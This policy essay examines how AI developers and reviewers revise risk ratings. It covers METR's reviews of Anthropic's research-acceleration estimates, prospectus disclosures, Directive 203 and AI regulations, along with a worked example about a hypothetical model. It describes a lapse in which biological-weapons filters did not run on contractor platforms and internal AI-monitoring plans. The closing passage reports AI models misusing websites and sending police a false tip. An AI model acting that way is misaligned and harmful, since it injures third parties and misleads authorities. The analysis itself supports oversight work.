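Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" in February. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the rating rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, as METR pointed out in its review.

METR published the review in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small and the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A sample of 16 can easily miss a minority view. If one employee in ten thought the model could do their job, a random sample of that size would include none of them 19 percent of the time.

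METR also found a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had considered whether its models could fully automate research but had overlooked the possibility that they might speed it up substantially before then. METR recommended a bigger survey with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which are signs of acceleration that appear before its results.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but more evidence had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and there were no public reports of it automating any of them. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company that automated its own research might well not disclose it.

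The August Risk Report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before. METR's reviews show that the rating had been "very low" in February, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report, describes it as staying at "low". By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

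Anthropic judged from its leading indicators that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". It was reasonably sure that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but Zinner notes that Anthropic also called its models "a key factor" in keeping that faster trend going.

In November METR published a review of this part of the report, based on access to the private version. It calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. At that pace a company makes two years of baseline progress in 371 days, compared with 365 days at a factor of 2. The public report's phrase "less than a factor of 2" would also be true of a speed-up of 1.2, so its readers could not tell how close the company was to its threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating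 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who read both the card and the public report could place it between 1.5 and 2.

METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible, because something can be plausible but less likely than not. In a study it published alongside the review, METR gave a similar estimate a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the July figure was about as uncertain, the chance that the true pace was above 2 was a little under half. If there was also a 70 percent chance that AI was a substantial cause, independently of the pace, the chance that Anthropic had met both conditions would be about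 one in three.

The policy already used the word "expect", which makes Anthropic's August position harder to defend, because a company with a pace of 1.97 needs to expect only a very slight increase to expect a doubling. Anthropic could still have had good reasons for saying that it had not met the threshold. It may have thought that progress was about to slow, or that AI was too small a part of the cause. The forecasts it held in July would help to show whether it did, but they are not public.

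### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of the August report was part of this larger study of the acceleration, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training such as the computing power used in each area, records of improvements in algorithms, and surveys of how much each team thought AI was helping. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers. In return, Anthropic could redact anything it chose from METR's roughly 100-page report. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

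METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, against time and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026.

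The researchers' overall judgement was less precise. They thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right. METR warns that it may have overestimated the acceleration by giving too little weight to this limitation, to causes other than AI, or to reasons why Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. It may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates the models' practical effects.

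METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the same figure. At twice the baseline pace, AI would add 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI Anthropic would move at 1.2 times the baseline.

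With these figures, whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends on which pace it has to double. Progress is twice as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic has therefore met the threshold if it has to double its earlier pace, with AI as a substantial part of the cause, but not if it has to double the pace it would have had this year without AI. The first reading fits the policy better, because the requirement that AI caused a "substantial part" of the doubling would be unnecessary if AI had to cause all of it. Cotra also reads the policy this way, and she concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

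Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR could report that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and it could quote researchers. One said the team had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude". Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that Claude was doing almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

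Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that METR had not expected to find a marked acceleration, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growing supplies of computing power. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that the researchers disagreed among themselves. Outsiders can't tell which of them the redacted evidence supports.

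### Other readings of the same chart

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the benchmark scores might include a one-off jump. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a sudden gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) left out the smaller Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the scores quite well.

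| Pace relative to baseline | Basis | Time to make two years of baseline progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Ord, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 17.1 months |
| 1.63 | dprkay, with a jump and a steeper slope | 14.7 months |
| 1.9 | METR, from benchmark scores alone | 12.6 months |
| 2 (could be 1.3 to 3) | METR, from all its evidence | 12 months (8 to 18.5) |

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the chart was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly always found a pace of about 2. These checks are reassuring about the arithmetic but do less to answer Ord, because repeated analyses of the same few models can all mistake a jump for a trend.

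The blogger nostalgebraist disputed the cause of the speed-up rather than its size. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, he pointed out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit a year later. METR's warning that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow gives this possibility some support. The speed-up also looked smaller when METR compared Anthropic with its competitors instead of with its own past.

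METR answers that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and according to nostalgebraist, coding agents were not good enough at the time to have caused it. If one change in training methods could produce a lasting acceleration at OpenAI, it could probably do so at Anthropic. The public evidence is therefore much stronger for a substantial acceleration than for the claim that AI caused 80 percent of it.

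### The wording in the share prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had to tell investors about the risks. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compared what the company wrote about acceleration in the three versions.

In October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the amended version it also warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November Anthropic removed the statement about current models and wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models,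 not on anything it had seen in current ones. It added that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that further reports would follow.

METR published its two reports on 5 November, between the amendments, but the timing alone doesn't show that the reports caused the change. Companies often revise a prospectus after comments from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that reviews it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that revisions can also reflect new business developments or management's own choices about what to disclose. A company also has a reason to include strong warnings, since investors may sue if it leaves out a risk that later hurts them. Anthropic may well have changed its mind about the evidence, but it may also have become more cautious in describing the same evidence.

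Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated the day before the second amendment. Anthropic wrote there that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That statement and the one in the amendment can both be true, as in the example of Heron's developer, where today's score of 118 does not show a doubling but the expected score of 124 does. Anthropic also had stronger unreleased models, so Mythos 5.2 was not the best evidence of its current pace.

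Anthropic relied on expectation even though METR had just estimated that the pace had already doubled. Anthropic's own estimate of past progress may still have been slightly below a factor of 2, or it may have accepted METR's estimate of the pace but doubted that AI had caused enough of it. In either case, the clause about expectations allowed the company to announce a decision before settling the dispute about the past.

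Commenting on the August report, Mowshowitz had predicted that AI companies would modify or ignore thresholds they had technically crossed. Anthropic did neither when it declared this threshold met, and it deserves some credit for that. But it made the declaration in a paragraph of a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Leading and lagging indicators

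A trend in benchmark scores is a lagging indicator, which means it records a change after it has happened. Suppose the pace of research doubles overnight on 1 January. An average over the previous twelve months will show a pace of 1.25 times baseline at the end of March, 1.5 at the end of June and 2 only at the end of December. Training and testing a model can add months to the delay. An analyst can shorten this delay by fitting a new slope from the date of the change, as METR did, but then has few models to base the estimate on.

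Outsiders wait even longer, because they see only released models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in a system card for one of its Haiku models, and adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

Leading indicators are available earlier but are harder to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Staff estimates of their own productivity and the share of research that Claude does alone have similar problems. If Cotra's model is right, a tenfold gain in labour could correspond to a doubling of the rate of progress, but a small change in her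 assumptions would give a different rate.

Despite this uncertainty, a company should act on its forecasts. Anthropic, for example, needs time to set up the measures it plans to take at the threshold. Under a plan it calls "eyes on everything", it would record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and for concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all the outside participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. If these preparations took six months and the company waited for a twelve-month average to reach 2 before starting them, they would be ready eighteen months after the pace doubled. By then the company would have made three years' worth of progress at the baseline pace.

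If the company acts early and the forecast is wrong, it will have spent money on security and monitoring sooner than it needed to. That seems a small loss compared with being eighteen months late, so it makes sense to declare the threshold met even when a doubling is somewhat less likely than not. This conclusion also follows from the rule that if an assessor expects to revise her judgement later, she should revise it now.

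However, a forecast that justifies a decision to people who have seen it may not justify it to anyone else. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not describe because of the redactions. Suppose that by the end of 2027 Anthropic's progress has been only 1.5 times the baseline. The company could say that it had meant later models, or that it had expected an acceleration and been mistaken, and nobody outside the company could tell which was true.

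The same secrecy would protect a company that wanted to avoid declaring its threshold met. It could privately forecast a pace of 2.5 and publish only its lower estimate of past progress. Outsiders can now dispute the August judgement because METR published the figure of 1.97, but they have no comparable figure for what Anthropic expected at the time.

### What Anthropic would have to publish

Anthropic could make its determination checkable with a forecast of a few sentences, using the scale of the existing AECI chart. By dprkay's reading, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, and METR's ratio of 1.9 implies that they gained about 15 a year before October 2025. Doubling that earlier rate would mean gaining about 15 points every six months.

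Suppose Anthropic wrote that it was 75 percent confident that, within six months of finishing Model 4, it would have an internal model scoring at least 15 points higher. If its best model at the deadline scored 16 points higher, the forecast would be correct. A gain of 11 or 12 points would mean progress at about 1.5 times the old pace, and a gain of 7 or 8 would mean a return to the old pace. One miss would not prove the forecast unreasonable, since Anthropic had allowed a 25 percent chance of it, but the company would have to explain what had happened. To keep the comparison fair, it would have to fix the benchmarks and the baseline in advance.

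This forecast would cover the pace of progress but not its cause. To address the cause, Anthropic could publish how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI and why, and forecast something that should change if that estimate is right, such as the share of research work that Claude does from start to finish. If progress kept speeding up while that share stayed at a quarter, the case for AI as the main cause would be weaker, though AI could still be helping people work faster.

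Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, has defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

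This is a good argument for hiding methods but a much weaker one for hiding an expected score, since Anthropic has already let METR publish the scores of its unreleased models. A forecast on the same scale would reveal roughly when the next model was due and how good it might be, but not how to build it. Competitors could still benefit from knowing that Anthropic expects a large improvement, because they would learn that one was probably possible.

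If Anthropic considers even that too sensitive, it could give METR a dated forecast and let METR publish it with the result after the deadline. METR has already seen some of the company's forecasts for a future model, so this would take little extra work. The agreement would have to remove Anthropic's right to redact the comparison, or the company could hide a badly wrong forecast. The public still couldn't check the determination when it mattered most, but Anthropic would have to choose its numbers knowing they would be published.

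Some relevant evidence has appeared since the determination. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Later that month, OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen over time (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). OpenAI urged other developers to publish the same record and proposed using it to help pace AI development. Its example suggests that a developer can disclose a trend in results without disclosing the methods behind it, but a record of past results would not show what Anthropic expects.

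McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its policy. Besides the past trend, that analysis would need to include the forecast Anthropic based its determination on, or at least the date when METR may release that forecast.

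## What an assessor must write down when a judgement changes

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the most developed written standard for revising judgements about threats, requires an American intelligence analyst who changes a major judgement to explain the change in the same document. By contrast, when Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, it left the explanation for later.

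### The origin of Directive 203

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had based some judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty in them. Analysts could then treat a tentative conclusion from an earlier report as established.

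Congress passed a reform law later that year, prompted by this failure and by the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), the law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and set out four standards for analysis. ODNI's directive raised the number to eight in 2007 and nine in 2015. The table lists the nine standards in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with analysts' one-word name for each and an example of what it would mean for Heron.

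| Standard | What a report must do | Example for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourcing | Describe the quality of its sources, data and methods | Say that the first trial lasted one afternoon |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood and the analyst's confidence, and explain both | Give the 2 percent and say how much evidence supports it |
| 3. Distinguishing | Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Label "criminals are no more skilled than our novices" as an assumption |
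| 4. Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Ask whether the novices failed only for lack of time |
| 5. Relevance | Explain what the findings mean for the reader | Tell companies which systems are exposed |
| 6. Logic | Argue clearly and acknowledge contrary information | Mention the novice who succeeded with only a search engine |
| 7. Consistency | Explain how its judgements compare with earlier ones | Say why "low" became "moderate" |
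| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgement possible, and not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong | Choose a rating even though the trial was small |
| 9. Visual | Use charts and tables where they help | Show the results of both trials side by side |

### What the seventh standard asks for

Under the seventh standard, a report must state whether its major judgements match or differ from those in earlier published analysis, or say that it is the first on its topic. The explanation can be short, but ODNI tells analysts to avoid boilerplate and make clear how "new information or different reasoning" led to the judgement. Heron's analyst would therefore have to name the step in her reasoning that changed.

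New information corresponds to new evidence, and different reasoning corresponds to re-analysis. A corrected error could probably count as new information, but a redefinition fits neither category. The directive has less need for a third category because it fixes the meaning of its probability terms for every agency, so an analyst can't quietly change what "likely" means.

The standard also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements, such as those between agencies. Anthropic did something similar in August by publishing a review of its Risk Report by one of its models. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company".

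Directive 203 protects the officials who read intelligence reports and doesn't require agencies to explain anything to the public. The CIA's public statement on the origin of COVID-19 gave no reason for its new position, but a classified version could have met the directive's standard.

### How an old rating survives new evidence

A rating can stay unchanged despite a great deal of contrary evidence if the evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose ten findings about Heron reach its developer over a year, and each is 1.3 times as likely if a serious attack is coming as if it is not. The first would raise the estimate from 2 percent to 2.6. That is still "low", so the analyst files the finding and keeps the published figure. When the second arrives, she starts from 2 percent again and reaches the same conclusion.

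By the end of the year she has dismissed all ten, although together they should have raised the estimate to 22 percent, which is "high" on the developer's scale. The fourth should have been enough for "moderate". (This assumes that the findings are independent.)

Experiments suggest that individuals tend to overreact to weak evidence, but a published rating changes only in steps. An organisation can therefore ignore findings that worry its own analysts.

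The seventh standard helps because the analyst must compare everything she now knows with the last published judgement each time she writes a report. But it has an exception for recurrent reports, such as daily updates in a crisis, which must note changes but need not confirm that a judgement still holds. Evidence is most likely to arrive in small pieces in these reports. An AI developer could avoid the problem by recording its current estimate in every system card, even when the rating stays the same.

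### Words for likelihood and confidence

The directive gives analysts seven terms for likelihood: "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent), "very unlikely" (5 to 20), "unlikely" (20 to 45), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55), "likely" (55 to 80), "very likely" (80 to 95) and "almost certain" (95 to 99). Analysts may instead use a parallel set, from "remote" to "nearly certain", but a report that mixes the two sets must carry a disclaimer.

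A fixed scale of probability terms prevents some misunderstandings, but it would work badly for AI risk without numbers beside it. An estimate can triple from 6 percent to 18 percent and still be "very unlikely". The scale also has no term for probabilities below 1 percent, where many estimates of catastrophe lie, so it would not show a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 200.

An analyst must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may merge the two and remember that an attack is very unlikely. Two sentences are clearer, as in "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have run only one small trial."

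Recording the estimate separately from the confidence in it also shows some revisions that a single rating would hide. A larger trial might leave Heron's estimate at 2 percent but raise the developer's confidence in it. Anyone waiting for better evidence before relying on the rating would want to know that.

### Do the standards work?

ODNI checks whether agencies follow the directive. Its archived web page *Objectivity* describes how the office evaluates hundreds of reports from all the agencies, interviews senior officials who read them, and surveys analysts about objectivity. Evaluators score each report on every standard, using a four-point scale.

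Bishop, a research fellow at the intelligence agencies' own university, writes that the standards have steadily improved the rigour of analysis, as measured by these scores. His source is an article from 2011, four years before ODNI adopted the present nine standards. The scores also mainly measure whether reports comply with the standards. A report can describe its sources, state its uncertainty and explain why a judgement changed, and still be wrong. To find out whether the standards make judgements more accurate, someone would have to compare the judgements with what later happened, ideally for both high-scoring and low-scoring reports.

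Some critics think the standards are too basic to contribute much to good analysis, and they object to scoring finished reports as if the reports came off a production line. Others doubt that small improvements are enough for an increasingly complex world. Bishop reports that many critics still prefer the standards to what existed before, and he thinks the standards improve the worst work more than the best.

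The production-line objection seems strongest against the seventh standard, because requiring an analyst to explain her decision can't stop her from rationalising it. But the explanation does give her colleagues a specific claim to check, which most AI developers don't have to provide.

### What AI rules require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to developers that choose to sign it. The table shows when each requires an explanation, an update or a report.

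| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: safety framework | A material modification of the framework | 30 days, with a justification | The public |
| SB 53: transparency report | A new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | The public |
| SB 53: risk from internal use | The passage of time | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | A state emergency office |
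| SB 53: critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A state emergency office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| EU Code: model report | Reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks | A reasonable time, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office |

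SB 53 requires a justification only for a changed policy. Heron's developer would have to publish its reasons if it made a material change to the cut-off for "moderate", but not if it kept the cut-off and raised Heron from "low" to "moderate". This rule should make developers less likely to weaken their frameworks without explanation, though the California Legislature did not define a "material modification".

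Other parts of the law apply to judgements indirectly. A transparency report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, but the developer doesn't have to compare it with the previous assessment or update it after a change of mind. The quarterly summaries could reveal a changed judgement to state officials, who receive them confidentially. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. So a developer that had privately concluded that Heron was dangerous could not safely repeat that the risk was low, but it might be allowed to say nothing.

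The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes Heron's $10 million attacks because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, it also requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directed would apparently fall outside this part of the definition however much damage it did.

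The EU Code comes closer to covering changed judgements. A developer has to justify accepting a model's risks and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. New capabilities, a serious incident or better testing methods can require an update, which must include a log of what changed and why. If the update is needed because the developer modified the model, the developer has to finish it before releasing the modified version.

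However, the developer decides what counts as "material" and how long is "reasonable", and the public may see only a summary. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, so two developers with the same evidence could disagree about whether a justification still holds. The main trigger is a weakened case for accepting a risk, so a developer that finds a risk is smaller than it thought may have no duty to say so before the next scheduled update.

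### A register of assumptions

An assessor can't tell when a justification no longer holds unless she knows what it depended on. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts, who noted that a risk model contains many assumptions, such as how often attackers try, how much skill each step takes and how well defences work. People usually set these assumptions when they build the model, and they may later become false. Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking each one with its evidence and the assessor's confidence in it. It would also be useful to record, for each assumption, the signs that would change the judgement, which Directive 203 tells analysts to identify.

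Part of such a register for Heron might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter checks all traffic | A test on ordinary accounts in March | High for ordinary accounts, low for others | Any route by which requests avoid the filter |
| A criminal does no better than a novice with one afternoon | None; it follows from how the developer designed the trial | Low | A trial in which novices have a week |
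| About fifty criminals a month try to use Heron | Records of banned accounts | Moderate | A sharp rise in bans, or a police report of an organised group |
| Most companies fix known flaws within a month | An industry survey from last year | Moderate | A newer survey showing longer delays |

When a new finding arrives, the developer can find the rows of the register it affects and recalculate the estimate. It should spend most of its effort on the assumptions that affect the estimate most. If doubling the time companies take to fix flaws barely changes the estimate, an error in that row is tolerable. The developer should also check whether one finding affects several rows, because a model that gets better at writing attack code will probably also get better at evading detection. Ten assumptions form 45 pairs that might be linked, which is a good reason to keep the register short.

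The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that assessors should update it when the evidence changes as well as on a schedule. Suitable triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a core assumption. An assessor who updates only on a schedule may react too slowly when things change fast and waste effort when they don't.

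Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors review slow-moving matters such as safety culture periodically, respond to releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor software settings and other fast-changing features automatically. Combining these approaches seems right, because an event can trigger a review only if somebody notices it.

### Anthropic's correction of its February verdict

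Anthropic had a safeguard failure that nobody noticed for eleven months. In May 2025 it began deploying models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no alerts to review.

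A purely event-driven review would probably have missed this. The register would still have listed "the filter checks all traffic" as sound, since no new information contradicted it. A monthly test that sent one forbidden request through every route could have found the gap within weeks.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately sought harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This finding is less reassuring if Sonnet 5 was likely to miss harmful conversations.

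Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. These judgements are compatible because the search of past conversations was about what contractors had done, while a risk rating also covers what they could have done. Anthropic acknowledged that before April someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers.

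The company also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar gaps it did not know about. In April it had learned of another problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to its models. Mowshowitz thought it was right to worry about possible further gaps. If someone claimed to have got around the filters, he would now think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether, without needing a jailbreak.

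A developer should correct an old verdict if it relied on a false premise that the developer could have checked at the time, but not if the only change is new evidence that nobody could have had then. Under a similar rule in accounting, a firm that discovers a material error corrects its earlier figures, but a firm that revises an estimate because of new information changes only the current and later ones. If developers rewrote their old verdicts after every new finding, readers could no longer see how good the developers' past judgement had been.

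Anthropic's filter gap clearly counts as an error, because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Correcting the February rating also changes the trend. The corrected rating was "low", the same as August's, so the risk had not grown, and closing the gap in April may even have reduced it. A reader who compared August's rating with the original February one would think that the risk had grown.

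Readers need both the original verdict and the corrected one. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February section on automated research, it published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. With both versions, readers can see whether METR had changed its mind or was responding to a different text. A log of corrections should also record whether any judgement depended on the mistake. For example, Anthropic corrected findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and a reader would want to know whether any conclusion changed as a result.

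The filters were running on the platforms by April, but the public learned of the gap only in August. Anthropic promises in its policy that each Risk Report will cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described before, and what they mean for the level of risk. But the policy requires publication between reports only for more capable or riskier models, so a correction about a broken safeguard can wait up to six months for the next report. The policy also doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to explain why a rating differs from the last one.

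The law might not have made the news public sooner. A filter gap with no known harm doesn't seem to fit any of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. The EU Code would probably have required a signatory to update its model report if its case for accepting the risk relied on the filters, but the update would have gone to the AI Office.

### A specimen change note

Suppose that six months after Heron's release, its developer discovers that the filter has never run on traffic from two resellers. This made a serious attack half as likely again. The developer has also just finished its second trial with novices. Its change note could fit on a page:

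| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Heron, released 3 March. Note of 14 September. |
| Outcome | A novice uses Heron in at least one attack that costs a company more than $10 million, within twelve months of the assessment. |
| Rating | "Low" in March, "moderate" now. |
| Likelihood | 2 percent in March, 9 percent now. |
| Confidence | Low in March. Moderate now, because a second trial has tested the same ability. |
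| New evidence | 11 of 20 novices succeeded in the second trial, against 4 of 20 in the first. This raises the estimate from 2 percent to 8. The reseller error suggests that other safeguards may have gaps, which adds 1 point. |
| Corrected error | The filter did not run on traffic from two resellers between 3 March and 2 September. The developer has closed this gap, so it does not otherwise affect the current estimate. |
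| Re-analysis | None. |
| Definitions and caution | Unchanged. "Moderate" still begins at 5 percent, and the developer still rates by its central estimate. |
| March verdict | Corrected from 2 percent to 3 because of the reseller error. The rating would still have been "low". The March report now carries a notice. |
| Past exposure | With hindsight from the second trial, the risk was about 12 percent a year until 2 September. Companies should check their network records from that period. |
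| Least certain assumption | The filter now checks all traffic. The developer will send a forbidden request through every route each week, and any answer would show that the assumption is false. |
| Disagreement | Two of seven reviewers would have kept "low", because several novices in the second trial had taken programming courses. |
| Interests | The new rating restricts features that bring in a tenth of Heron's revenue. The sales team saw a draft and asked for a delay, which the reviewers refused. |
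| Action | From today, only vetted customers can use the network-security features. |
| Next review | 14 December, or immediately if the developer finds another unfiltered route, confirms a serious attack involving Heron or gives the model better tools. |

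## Accuracy and advocacy in telling the public about risk

Few people would read a change note like Heron's. Most would hear about the new rating from a headline, a company blog post or a politician. Whoever tells them may have two aims: accuracy, which means leaving the audience with the beliefs that the evidence supports, and advocacy, which means choosing what to say about a risk to influence what the audience does. An assessor can often pursue both, because people who understand a risk tend to respond to it better. The aims conflict when an accurate statement would not produce the response she wants.

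### Four ways to present a 2 percent risk

In March, Heron's developer estimated, with low confidence, a 2 percent chance that a novice would carry out a serious attack within a year. If it wanted only to inform people, it would publish that figure, describe the attack and explain why its confidence was low. It could instead use the same estimate to alarm or reassure people if its aim was to persuade them.

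| Practice | To alarm | To reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | "We put the chance at 10 percent." | "We put the chance at 0.1 percent." |
| Selective emphasis | "Novices succeeded four times as often with Heron as with a search engine." | "Sixteen of 20 novices failed even with Heron's help." |
| Worst-case (or best-case) framing | "The chance could be as high as 8 percent." | "The chance could be as low as 0.5 percent." |
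| Open recommendation | "The chance is 2 percent. We think that is too high, and the law should require filters." | "The chance is 2 percent. We think that is acceptable, and no new law is needed." |

In selective emphasis, every statement is true, but the speaker leaves out facts that would change the audience's mind. Both statements in that row describe the same trial. Worst-case framing replaces the central estimate with the worst end of the range. Engineers do this openly when they design a bridge for the heaviest load it might carry, but it misleads anyone who mistakes the figure for the best estimate. An open recommendation is also advocacy, but listeners can accept the 2 percent figure without accepting the advice.

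Disputes over risk are often about emphasis. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused several outside websites, and that one had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the company wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both could be right, because Anthropic was describing the harm done and the police were describing how long a worse incident might have gone unnoticed.

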